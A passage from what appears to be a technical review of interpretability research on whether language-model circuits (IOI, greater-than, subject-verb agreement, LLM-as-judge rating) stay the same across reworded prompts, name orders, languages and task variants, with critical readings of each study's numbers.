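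| S-inhibition | 8.6 | neither, roughly | John, by more than two to one |
| S-inhibition | 8.10 | John | John, to about the same degree |

Heads 0.1 and 0.10 are in the first layer, with no ablated component before them, so we would expect their attention to stay the same. The first head to shift is 3.0. The shift then reaches 5.5 and 5.9, and through them 8.6, which gives the second "John" about twice as much attention in the circuit as in the full model. All the name-movers favour "Mary" more than in the full model. The previous-token heads hardly change.

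Heads 7.3 and 7.9 don't shift. They attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, and Nainani and colleagues suggest that this is how GPT-2 small still manages the task fairly well. It is less clear why these heads prefer the second "John", because in every DoubleIO prompt it is both the last name before the blank and the subject of the final clause. These prompts therefore can't distinguish a head that favours the most recent repetition from one that recognises the giver.

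### The circuits found on the variants

To find the circuits that the full model uses on the variants, Nainani and colleagues then started with the original circuit and restored paths that the ablation had cut. Restoring paths from the first "Mary" made little difference. Restoring ten edges from the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads lowered the DoubleIO logit difference from 2.722 to 1.621. On TripleIO, restoring twenty edges from the second and third "Mary" lowered it from 3.174 to 0.974. Once the duplicate-token heads received input from the second "Mary" again, the circuit lost its advantage over the full model. This is the best evidence for their account of S2 hacking because it comes from an intervention and not only from a comparison of attention patterns.

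Extending the circuit helps more on TripleIO than on DoubleIO. On TripleIO, the error in the logit difference shrinks from 1.95 to 0.25. On DoubleIO, where the full model's logit difference is 2.118, the frozen circuit is 0.60 too high and the extended one is 0.50 too low. The extended circuits have a faithfulness of 0.765 on DoubleIO and 0.79 on TripleIO (the paper's table prints 0.778 for TripleIO, but 0.974 / 1.227 is 0.79). Both are below the 0.895 that the original circuit reaches on its own prompts.

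Both extended circuits use the original 26 heads, so the component overlap is 100%. They have 120 and 130 edges, including all 110 from the original circuit, which gives edge overlaps of 92% (110 / 120) and 85% (110 / 130). The procedure heavily favoured high overlap because it started from the original circuit and only added to it. All 110 original edges were bound to remain, even any that had stopped mattering, so the 92% overlap shows only that ten edges were added. An EAP-IG overlap of 0.92 between two independently discovered circuits would be a much stronger result.

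The overlap between heads has better support, because Nainani and colleagues also repeated the path patching of Wang and colleagues on the new prompts. They measured every head's direct effect on the logits, then its effect on the name-movers' queries, and then its effect, from each relevant token, on the values of the S-inhibition heads. This search could have found new heads, but the same heads had the largest effects at each stage. On the new prompts, however, the early heads also had an effect from the second "Mary", in the opposite direction to their effect from the second "John".

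The 100% component overlap holds only if a head counts as the same component at every position. Wang and colleagues, however, count the same head at different positions as separate nodes. By that definition, a duplicate-token head that acts at the second "Mary" is a new node, so the overlap is below 100%.

### Has the circuit generalized?

Nainani and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well". I think that is a fair reading of the path patching results for the heads. It is hard to reconcile with a faithfulness of 2.586 if "circuit" means what Wang and colleagues tested, which was certain heads at certain positions with everything else ablated. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen circuit is not faithful to the model on the variants.

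Their claim that the heads keep their functions also needs qualifying. They compared each head's attention on the original prompts with its attention on the variants, at the token that matters most for that head. Inside the circuit, most heads changed by less than 0.05. In the full model, several heads changed more, especially the name-movers. The stability is therefore partly a product of the test, because the ablation hides the second "Mary" from later heads, which then behave much as they would if it weren't there.

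In the full model, the S-inhibition heads still inhibit whichever repeated name reaches them, whether or not it is the subject, so Nainani and colleagues drop the S and call them inhibition heads. The three-step algorithm would fit the results better with a similar change: each repetition lowers a name's logit by some amount, and the model outputs the name whose logit has been lowered less. This would explain why the logit difference shrinks from 3.48 to 2.12 to 1.23 as "Mary" is repeated more, whereas an all-or-nothing rule would predict a collapse at the first repetition.

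It is not settled how the model picks the indirect object when both names are repeated. Nainani and colleagues found that both the full model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when the indirect object's name comes before the subject's. They connect this with head 2.2, a previous-token head that pays more attention to whichever name appeared first. Head 4.11, the other previous-token head, treats the two names alike. The effect is puzzling because, in the original account, a previous-token head helps the induction heads find the name to avoid. If head 2.2 favours the indirect object's name when it comes first, the name-movers should avoid that name more, and the model should do worse on those prompts. Nainani and colleagues leave a fuller study of the mechanism to later work.

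### Tracing what each head receives

The effect of name order raises a question that a list of heads and edges can't answer. If the same heads appear on prompts in both orders, they may still receive different information. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, study that information directly. Their method, ACC++, builds a separate circuit for each prompt and identifies the signals that caused each head to attend where it did. (ACC stands for attention-causal communication.)

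The method relies on a way of taking a head's attention score apart. Before the softmax converts scores into attention weights, the score for attending from position d to position s is x_dᵀ Ω x_s. Here x_d and x_s are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, and Ω is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits Ω into separate parts, which gives

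score = Σₖ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

Each k can be thought of as a channel with weight σₖ. On that channel, the head reads direction uₖ at the position it attends from and direction vₖ at the position it attends to. A token pair scores highly if the tokens carry matching content on a heavily weighted channel. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels.

ACC++ then goes through these steps:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions between which it attends strongly.
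2. Split the vector at position d into the outputs of all earlier components, and split each output by channel. Every combination of a component and a channel is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate with integrated gradients how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight. The calculation takes the softmax into account, so a candidate that raises the scores of all positions equally gets no credit.
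4. Remove the candidates, starting with the largest contributor, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The candidates removed are the signals.
5. Do the same for the position attended to, and then repeat the whole procedure for the heads that sent the signals.

The trace begins at the components that write directly to the answer's logit. For English IOI prompts, the threshold is 2.5 times the weight each position would get if the head spread its attention evenly. The circuits for GPT-2 small average 85 nodes and 154 edges.

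ACC++ needs neither a corrupted partner nor an average over other prompts, so it has no template constants that could erase a second "Mary". But it explains only why heads attend where they do, and when a signal comes from an MLP block, the trace stops there without finding what caused the block to send it. Its threshold is also a rule of thumb, and lowering it gives larger circuits. Franco and colleagues checked that the signals matter for the task and not only for attention. Removing them from the residual stream changed IOI performance far more than removing random signals did, although the stream barely changed (the cosine similarity before and after was close to 0.99).

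### GPT-2 small's circuits depend on name order, Pythia's on wording

Franco and colleagues generated 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of the 15 templates and two name orders. They traced a circuit for each prompt the model got right and measured the distance between each pair of circuits as one minus their Jaccard overlap. They compared edges together with their channels, so two circuits that use the same edge but a different channel count as different. An algorithm then grouped the circuits by similarity, without any information about the templates.

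In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order into an ABBA group (indirect object first) and a BABA group (subject first), with no clear division by template within either group. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many small groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In Google's Gemma-2 2B, the circuits tended to separate ABBA from BABA, but several groups mixed prompts with different name orders and wordings. Franco and colleagues suspect that this model responds to finer details of the prompt.

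In this design, prompts with the same template and name order still differ in their names, places and objects, so a group can emerge only if changing the template or order matters more than those differences do. Franco and colleagues repeated the grouping with whole components and then with edges, and the groups became easier to separate at each finer level, so comparing only the components would have shown less of the difference.

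A separate group doesn't necessarily mean a new mechanism. In one Pythia template, the two people "were working at" a place, and in another they "were commuting to" it. The typical circuits for these templates share a mechanism and match closely, head for head, except that head 4.5 has an additional role in the second. This is probably because "commuting to" adds a second "to" to the sentence, so the model has to distinguish it from the "to" that introduces the recipient. Head 4.5 appears to mark the later one.

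### What head 9.9 receives in ABBA and BABA prompts

To find out what separates the two groups in GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues chose a representative from each, the circuit with the smallest average distance to the rest of its group. They added up the incoming signals for every attention head and compared the totals between the two representatives. Many heads received similar signals in both, and those to head 5.9 were almost identical. In some cases, a different head sent the same information. For example, the signals to head 3.2 in the BABA circuit closely matched those to head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit. But name-mover head 9.9, which copies the answer in both circuits, received very different signals. Their cosine similarity was negative at the final "to", so they pointed in partly opposite directions, and near zero on the side of the names.

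Franco and colleagues had a language model label each signal from the passages of ordinary text where it was strongest. Their representative BABA prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labeled as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, writes the same signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. In ordinary text, this signal is strong on, for example, the "2" in the paired variable names "arr1" and "arr2".

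The representative ABBA prompt is "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". The answer, "Justin", is now the first name in the pair, so the same cue would lead to the wrong name. The labels here are vaguer and refer to tokens that complete a structure or mirror an earlier element. Both circuits also use a signal for proper nouns, which several MLP blocks attach to the indirect object.

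These descriptions fit Wang and colleagues' finding that the S-inhibition heads mainly send information about position, but they suggest a different kind of position. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mostly the distance between the subject's two occurrences, while "second item in a pair" is a place in a list. The labels are too rough to settle which is right. A separate language model tested a large sample of labels by using them to tell passages where a signal was strong from random ones. Its median accuracy for GPT-2 small was 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5. By a statistical test on the same judgments, 63% of the labels for GPT-2 small did better than chance, against 50% for Pythia-160M and 31% for Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues used a stronger model for the two circuits described here, but they still call the interpretations suggestive. Each representative is also a single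 prompt, and these two differ in template as well as name order.

GPT-2 small may have one mechanism for both name orders or two. Franco and colleagues describe distinct mechanisms, but a single mechanism could also give a negative cosine similarity. The S-inhibition heads might write one variable that is positive if the name-movers should avoid the first name and negative if they should avoid the second, so its sign would differ between ABBA and BABA prompts. Patching experiments by Wang and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. S-inhibition outputs taken from prompts in the other name order made the model favour the other name, which suggests that both orders use a common code.

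A change of sign can't fully explain the difference between the two orders, however. Franco and colleagues recorded which component wrote to which channel, but not whether the value was positive or negative. If only the sign had changed, the two orders could have used the same components and channels, and there would be no reason for their circuits to split into two groups. The orders therefore probably differ both in the value of a shared variable and in how the model computes and transmits it. Swapping the signals on individual channels between ABBA and BABA prompts would show how large each difference is.

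### IOI in other languages

Translation changes the words of a prompt but keeps the task. Franco and colleagues cite *The Same but Different* (Ruochen Zhang, Qinan Yu and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that a model can use the same components on an IOI prompt and on its translation. Franco and colleagues then asked whether those components also receive the same signals.

The test used 800 prompts, built from four templates in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, in both name orders and with names natural to each language. The main model was mGPT, a multilingual relative of GPT. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks took part in all four languages, in agreement with the earlier work. But when compared by their signals, the circuits grouped first by name order, so that an English ABBA prompt was closer to a French ABBA prompt than to an English BABA prompt. Within each name order, they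 grouped by language, with some mixing between Spanish and Portuguese. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language and not by name order.

The obvious explanation is that part of the mechanism is common to all four languages and part is specific to each. Some of the language-specific part may be fairly superficial. The word before the blank is "to" in English, "a" in Spanish, "à" in French and "para" in Portuguese, so a signal that only identifies this word would separate the languages. The Spanish prompts also contain the pronoun "le", which indicates an indirect object before the end of the sentence and has no counterpart in the other three. Grouping by language could therefore reflect different cues in the sentences as well as different ways of choosing the name.

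Franco and colleagues also compared the distances between circuits with the distances between languages in URIEL+, a database of linguistic features. In mGPT, languages with more similar syntax had more similar circuits (a correlation of 0.83), and so did more closely related languages (0.88). In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84, and circuit distances showed no significant correlation with differences in sound systems or with geography. However, the four languages make only six pairs. Three pair English with a Romance language and three pair two Romance languages, so the difference between English and the others could produce most of the correlation.

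## Does rewording a prompt change which circuit is found?

Translating a prompt or reversing its names changes more than its wording. For a smaller change, researchers reword the prompt but keep its meaning and correct answer, then run circuit discovery again. So far, the overlap between the resulting circuits ranges from almost no shared edges to as much as between circuits found on two samples of identically worded prompts. The near-zero overlaps, however, come from prompts that differ in grammar as well as wording.

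### Paraphrased IOI and greater-than prompts

Méloux and colleagues paraphrased prompts for IOI and for the greater-than task, in which a model reads something like "The war lasted from the year 1332 to the year 13" and should continue with a number above 32. They ran EAP-IG on many paraphrased datasets and averaged the Jaccard overlap over all pairs of circuits. The mean was 0.799, almost the same as the 0.790 they found for freshly generated datasets. On this measure, rewording the prompts changes a circuit no more than generating new prompts does.

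The two averages cover different tasks, though. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts, which they considered too simple, so those prompts count only towards the average for fresh data. This matters most for the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's. On the five combinations of model and task that both averages share, the error is 0.15 for paraphrases and 0.16 for fresh data. The overall averages are 0.15 and 0.30, which makes paraphrasing look like an improvement, but nearly all of that gap comes from the two Llama models' errors of above 0.7 on fresh agreement prompts.

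The overlaps for those five combinations are as follows.

| Model and task | Bootstrapped datasets | Fresh datasets | Paraphrased datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
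| Mean | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

On IOI, paraphrased and fresh datasets give nearly the same results. On greater-than, one Llama model scores higher with paraphrases and the other with fresh datasets. Paraphrases have the higher mean only because of the last row, without which they would average 0.79 and fresh datasets 0.81.

Bootstrapping is a poor baseline here. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, circuits found on bootstrapped datasets gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits found on fresh datasets. Resampling alone seems unlikely to explain this gap, so the two experiments probably also differed in some other way.

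The circuits are also very small. When Méloux and colleagues compared discovery settings, the standard version of EAP-IG gave IOI circuits of 20 edges in GPT-2 small and 7 in each Llama model. Two 7-edge circuits that differ in one edge share 6 of their 8 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.75, so an average of 0.74 could mean that paraphrasing typically replaces about one edge.

Changing the method changed the circuit much more than rewording the prompt did. One variant computes gradients only on the clean and corrupted prompts, not on blends of the two. On IOI prompts in the instruction-tuned Llama, the circuit it found had an overlap of 0.071 with the median circuit across settings.

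The stability under paraphrasing is harder to interpret. In the figures from Méloux and colleagues, circuits averaged over paraphrased datasets are about as stable as circuits averaged over fresh ones, but this could happen even if the model used a different circuit for each wording. Suppose that it uses 100 edges for one wording and a different 100 for another. Circuits found separately for the two wordings would have no overlap. But if every dataset contains both wordings in equal numbers, each averaged circuit would draw on the same 200 edges, and the overlap between datasets could be close to 1. Méloux and colleagues don't explain how they produced the paraphrases or whether each dataset mixes several wordings.

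### One circuit for each prompt

Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by finding a separate circuit for every prompt. They cite an earlier version of the work by Méloux and colleagues as showing that paraphrasing can lead to "dramatically different circuits", but the published averages don't support that description. Wu and colleagues' own experiments provide stronger evidence.

For each task, they used CEAP (conductance-based EAP), their own version of EAP-IG, to score every edge on 1,000 prompts from several templates. They then compared the prompts by the ranking of all the edges and by the overlap between the circuits built from the top edges. They chose a circuit size at which the average unfaithfulness over the 1,000 prompts fell below 0.2.

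On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost no shared edges between circuits from different groups. Prompt-to-prompt noise can't explain the low overlap between groups, because it would also have reduced the overlap within them. Wu and colleagues report that templates also influenced the circuits in Pythia-160M and on the IOI and greater-than tasks.

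The result for IOI in GPT-2 small is weaker. Average unfaithfulness stayed above 0.2 even for the largest circuits tested, which had 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model's total. Two circuits of that size with randomly chosen edges would overlap by about 0.10.

The agreement templates are also not paraphrases of one another. They cover 15 constructions, each in a singular and a plural version, including "The [noun] from the [nouns]", "The [nouns] said the [noun]" and "The [noun] next to the [nouns]". The constructions differ in meaning and in the position of the noun that the verb agrees with. In nine of them, the model has to carry information about whether an earlier noun is singular or plural to the end of the prompt. In the other six, the relevant noun is the last word and the only difference between the clean and corrupted prompts, so no attention head needs to move that information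 from another position.

This difference might separate the two groups, although that is only a guess. An edge that carries a noun's number from one position to another could be essential for "The keys next to the cabinets" and irrelevant for "The teachers said the parent". We would then expect the model to use different edges for these prompts, so a low overlap between them would be weak evidence about the effect of rewording alone.

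### A circuit that seemed to have the opposite effect

Wu and colleagues also found a circuit for each of two agreement prompts and tested each circuit on the other prompt. The first prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second was the fragment "The teachers the parent", which might continue "likes are here". The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126. Wu and colleagues scored each circuit by the probability of the verb forms that are correct for the clean prompt minus the probability of the competing forms.

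| Measure | "The senators like…" | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, clean prompt | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Circuit found on the same prompt | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| Circuit found on the other prompt | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The circuit from "The teachers the parent" transferred fairly well to the senators prompt, where it reached 0.257 compared with the full model's 0.353. The circuit from the senators prompt had a negative score on "The teachers the parent", which Wu and colleagues interpret as the circuit pushing the model towards the wrong verb form.

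That conclusion depends on the corrupted prompt's score, which Wu and colleagues don't give for either prompt. A circuit that contributes nothing gets the same score as the corrupted prompt, and that score would normally be negative too, because the corrupted prompt here calls for the other verb form. If it was around −0.22 for "The teachers the parent", the borrowed circuit had no effect. If it was well above that, the circuit pushed the model toward the wrong verb form. Transfer failed in either case, but only the second would support a warning that a circuit can do the reverse of what a researcher intends.

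The two prompts also differ in the position of the relevant noun, which is near the beginning of the first and is the last word of the second.

### Is a complete circuit for a task out of reach?

Wu and colleagues argue from these results that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because different templates activate different circuits and a task can take too many forms to test them all. They add that researchers who edit a circuit to change the model's behaviour therefore can't be sure how the edit will affect templates they haven't tried.

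The argument has a gap, because an unlimited number of templates need not involve an unlimited number of circuits. In Wu and colleagues' clearest example, 15 constructions fall into only two groups. If new constructions kept falling into those two, a researcher could describe both circuits, combine them, and have something close to a complete account of agreement in GPT-2 small. The argument therefore depends on whether the number of groups levels off as the number of templates grows. Wu and colleagues didn't test this, but they could use the same method to do so, adding templates a few at a time and counting the groups.

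Low overlap is also weak evidence for separate mechanisms, since Chen and colleagues found nearly disjoint circuits for the same task, IOI. Wu and colleagues describe the models as using redundant algorithms, but they compared only which edges mattered and how those edges ranked. To establish their claim, they would have to show that the edges in each group do different things.

Their practical warning still holds despite these objections. A circuit that works on ten templates may not work on the eleventh, and the risk is greater if the first ten already needed several circuits. Wu and colleagues suggest using the similarity of circuits across known templates as a rough guide to how far to trust an intervention. They also propose defining a task as the set of prompts that activate the same circuit in the model. This would make an intervention's effects easier to predict, but every task would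 then have one circuit by definition. Asking whether circuits generalize would mean asking how many tasks, as humans define them, match the tasks defined this way.

### Do sparser models use one circuit for all templates?

If models use several circuits for what people regard as one task, a model with fewer connections might have to use just one. Wu and colleagues tested this on Python-writing models that Leo Gao and colleagues had trained with most weights held at zero. Gao and colleagues had found that such weight-sparse models have smaller task circuits, and one possible reason is that circuits for different templates have merged.

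One test task was to close a string with the type of quotation mark that opened it. The other was to choose what follows `else` or `elif`; only `else` should be followed directly by a colon and a new line. The templates were short pieces of code, such as a print statement or a loop. Wu and colleagues kept about 5.2% of the edges in each circuit and averaged the overlap over pairs of prompts from different templates.

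| Model | Quotation marks | `else` or `elif` |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million non-zero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |

The sparse model with 3.7 million non-zero weights is closest to the dense one in test loss. Its circuits for different templates overlapped no more than the dense model's did, and on quotation marks they overlapped less. Overlap rose as the weights became sparser, but only the sparsest model clearly exceeded the dense one, and only on one task. Also limiting the number of non-zero activations reduced the overlap on quotation marks further, to as little as 0.213.

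It is unclear whether the overlap between templates rises with sparsity because the algorithms merge. Wu and colleagues found that the overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, by about as much as the overlap between templates for quotation marks. A model with few weights may have to reuse the same parts for many purposes, which would increase the overlap between any two circuits even if their algorithms stayed separate.

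The overlaps are low compared with a perfect match, but they are at least eight times the roughly 0.027 expected from random circuits with 5.2% of the edges. They are also well above the near-zero overlap between the two groups of agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. Judging how much the template matters would also require the average overlap within a template, which Wu and colleagues show in their plots but leave out of their summary numbers.

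### Rewording the instructions in a rating prompt

The clearest evidence on true paraphrases comes from larger models and a different kind of task. People often use language models to grade text, and the grades can depend on how the prompt asks for them. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the circuits responsible. They asked models to rate text from 1 to 5 and paired each prompt with another of the same length that deserved a different rating. Then they scored the edges with position-aware edge attribution patching, a version of EAP that scores each edge separately at each token position. They traced the model's expected rating, the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities.

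To see how much the circuits depended on the wording, they repeated the procedure on two rewritten versions of each prompt:

- In the first, they reworded only the instruction. "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" became "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5."
- In the second, they also renamed the labels that introduce the text and rephrased the question. "Sentence:" became "Input:", and "Premise:" and "Hypothesis:" became "Statement A:" and "Statement B:".

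Feldhus and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B rate the grammar of a sentence, the similarity of two sentences, and how far one statement follows from another (entailment). On entailment in Qwen2.5-7B, the 200-edge circuits for the original and the reworded instruction had an edge overlap of 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–70%, and random edges by less than 5%. They conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does.

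That example is one of the more favourable ones. With circuits of 100 edges, the results for all three tasks are as follows.

| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Reworded instruction | Renamed labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 75.6% | 67.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75.2% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 61.7% | 74.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 34.9% | 56.2% | 34.1% |
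| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77.2% | 59.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 64.8% | 53.6% | 43.1% |
| Mean | 64.9% | 61.7% | 42.1% |

Resampling and rewording the instruction give similar mean overlaps, but the overlaps differ within each row. In four rows, the reworded prompts overlapped 8 to 18 points less than the two halves did. In the other two, they overlapped 12 to 21 points more.

A true ceiling couldn't be exceeded so easily. The two halves contain different sentences, and each has only half as many as the full set, whereas the rewritten prompts apparently ask about the same sentences as the originals. Splitting the data therefore adds noise that rewording doesn't. A fairer baseline would compare full-sized sets with the same wording but different sentences, and would probably give higher overlaps. Against that baseline, rewording the instruction might show a small but real effect.

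Renaming the labels has a larger effect. The mean overlap falls from 61.7% to 42.1%, within the 24–49% range that Feldhus and colleagues report for circuits from two different rating tasks. With only 50 edges, the overlap for sentence similarity in Qwen2.5-7B falls to 17.7%. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that part of the circuit's structure depends on the labels themselves, perhaps because the model gathers information at the label positions. But the second version also phrases the question differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

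Components changed less than edges. Between the first and second versions, mean edge overlap fell by about 20 points and mean component overlap by about 11, from 69% to 58%. The model seems to use many of the same heads and MLP blocks when the labels change, but the strongest connections between them differ. As in the study by Méloux and colleagues, the choice of method mattered at least as much as the wording. Over a wider set of tasks on these two models, a variant of the method that computes gradients by different rules found 200-edge circuits that shared only 42% of their edges with those found by the original method.

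Feldhus and colleagues also made a bigger change to the prompt, asking the models for a yes-or-no answer about the same text instead of a rating. They treated the edges common to both circuits as the part that makes the judgement. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, only 3 of the 17 heads they analysed belonged to both circuits, while nine were specific to ratings and five to yes-or-no answers. The models' answers to the two kinds of prompt were sometimes inconsistent. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences describing a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus and colleagues attribute such inconsistency to the parts that turn a judgement into an answer.

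### Using paraphrases to find the circuit

If each wording adds its own quirks, one remedy is to average over several wordings before choosing the circuit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Beyond Patching*, which introduces Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA). SCA uses gradients with respect to the model's weights, which indicate how a small change to each weight would affect task performance, and it doesn't need a corrupted version of each prompt.

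SCA ranks the attention heads and the two weight matrices of each MLP block as follows:

1. Take 100 examples of a task and write five paraphrases of each.
2. Compute the gradient for every paraphrase, and average the five gradients for each example.
3. Divide the weights into blocks, one for the attention heads in each layer and one for the MLP. Apply a singular value decomposition to the 100 averaged gradients in each block, and keep the main directions, enough to account for 95% of the total squared size of the gradients.
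4. Score each part by multiplying two numbers. One measures how consistently the block's gradients point the same way across examples, and the other measures how much of the block's main directions lies in that part's weights, adjusted for its size.

The averaging in step 2 is meant to keep what the paraphrases have in common and cancel what is peculiar to each. By step 3, each example has only one averaged gradient, so the decomposition can separate what the 100 examples share from how they differ. Zhang and colleagues also describe the decomposition as separating the task, in the leading directions, from paraphrase noise, in the rest, but any cancelling of differences in wording has already happened in step 2.

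Zhang and colleagues report that SCA matched or outperformed EAP and EAP-IG on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They judged each ranking by patching the highest-ranked heads between clean and corrupted prompts and measuring how quickly the behaviour changed. On IOI in GPT-2 small, SCA's top ten heads all belong to the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues. EAP-IG's top ten heads do too, although EAP-IG used no paraphrases.

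These results show that SCA can find important heads without corrupted prompts, but not that its circuits generalize better to new wordings, because the main experiments don't test the ranking on paraphrases held out from discovery. Two simpler scoring rules, based on the size or the direction of the same gradients, performed worse than SCA. That comparison tests the decomposition, since all three methods use gradients from the same paraphrases. To test the effect of using several paraphrases, one could rank heads using four wordings of each example, patch the top heads on the fifth, and compare the result with that of a ranking found from a single wording.

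Averaging also can't show whether the model uses different circuits for different wordings. If it uses one set of heads for some paraphrases and another set for the rest, both sets contribute to the average and SCA may rank both highly. The list would then cover every wording, but no single prompt would need all of it. And because SCA ranks components, not edges, it could miss the kind of change that Feldhus and colleagues found when they renamed the labels.

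### Why the results disagree

Differences in model and task cannot explain all of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues found the sharpest split in GPT-2 small, while Feldhus and colleagues used models with billions of parameters. But Méloux and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small, and their IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.89 under paraphrasing, whereas Wu and colleagues found that IOI circuits in the same model depended on the template.

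Averaging over prompts can probably hide differences between the circuits for individual prompts. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for individual IOI prompts split by name order, with no clear division by template within each order. Wu and colleagues used seven sentence frames for their IOI prompts, each in both orders, and counted the two orders as separate templates, so part of what they attribute to templates may be the effect of name order. Méloux and colleagues used the generator of Wang and colleagues, which also produces both orders. If their paraphrases kept this mixture, every dataset would contain both orders, and the averaged circuits would look alike even if the individual circuits were sharply divided.

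The amount of rewording also matters. The best evidence comes from Feldhus and colleagues, who varied it while keeping the models, tasks and discovery method the same. Overlap was close to the resampling level when they reworded the instruction and about 20 points lower when they also renamed the labels. Wu and colleagues' agreement prompts differ far more, because even the position of the relevant noun changes. Méloux and colleagues left agreement out of their paraphrasing experiment, so none of these researchers tested true paraphrases on the task with the largest differences between templates.

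Larger models make overlap harder to interpret. In Gemma-3-27B, two halves of the grammar data gave circuits that shared only 33.6% of their edges but 65.4% of their components. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that the model has several equivalent routes through the same components and that each half of the data picks out different ones. A researcher who reworded the prompts and found a 35% edge overlap in this model would have no reason to attribute the low overlap to the wording. The noise floor therefore has to be measured on the same model and task, with datasets of the same size.

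Most of these comparisons concern which edges a method finds, not whether a circuit still works after rewording. The circuit error that Méloux and colleagues report may be the exception. Their formula suggests that they took circuits found on paraphrases and ran them on the original prompts. They don't state this explicitly, but if it is correct, the low error for GPT-2 small on IOI (0.01) would be good evidence of transfer. Wu and colleagues exchanged circuits between two prompts that differ in grammar. A direct test would freeze a circuit found with one wording and measure its faithfulness on the same examples in another wording.

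## Does a circuit found on one version of a task explain the model on another version?

The most direct test is to freeze the circuit found on one version and measure its faithfulness on the other. An early study did this for a few number prompts. A much larger study later compared 136 pairs of task variants, and in most pairs the circuits transferred in only one direction.

### The greater-than circuit on other number prompts

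Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Their score was the total probability of the valid two-digit endings minus that of the invalid ones, and the full model scored 81.7%. In their circuit, seven attention heads copy the start year's last two digits to the end of the prompt, and the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 favour larger numbers. The circuit kept about 89% of the full model's score when the rest of the network received prompts with a start year ending in 01.

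They then tried prompts that call for the same comparison in other settings. YY stands for the two digits that the answer should exceed.

| Prompt | Share of the full model's performance that the circuit recovers |
|---|---|
| "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |

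On the list of numbers, GPT-2 small used the whole original circuit plus the layer 7 MLP and two more heads. Adding these components raised the figure to 90.3%, so the original circuit was still relevant there but incomplete.

The circuit also operates on prompts where it gives wrong answers. "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" calls for a number smaller than YY, but GPT-2 small predicts larger ones, and Hanna and colleagues found that it uses the same circuit to do so. The same happens with "lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7". The circuit would give a right answer on "17YY is smaller than 17", but there the model relies on other heads and MLP blocks and repeats YY.

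The circuit's scope therefore doesn't match what a person would call greater-than, and may be closer to "the end of a range". The model's wrong answers are useful evidence for the explanation, because accounting for mistakes is a harder test of a circuit than reproducing only correct answers. Most transfer studies can't run this test because they keep only the prompts or tasks that the model solves. However, the greater-than experiments were mainly qualitative, and every prompt kept the two-digit ending.

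### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Rai and colleagues tested transfer more systematically, on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the prompt states which object is in which box, and the model outputs the contents of one box. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeating list of names. They wrote 32 variants, which differ in syntax, complexity or domain.

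| Task | Syntax | Complexity | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | name order; active or passive | two people, three people, or an extra sentence about the indirect object | names or letters ("Person X") |
| Entity binding | which of eight boxes the prompt asks about; commas or periods | two to eight boxes | boxes labelled by letter or by colour |
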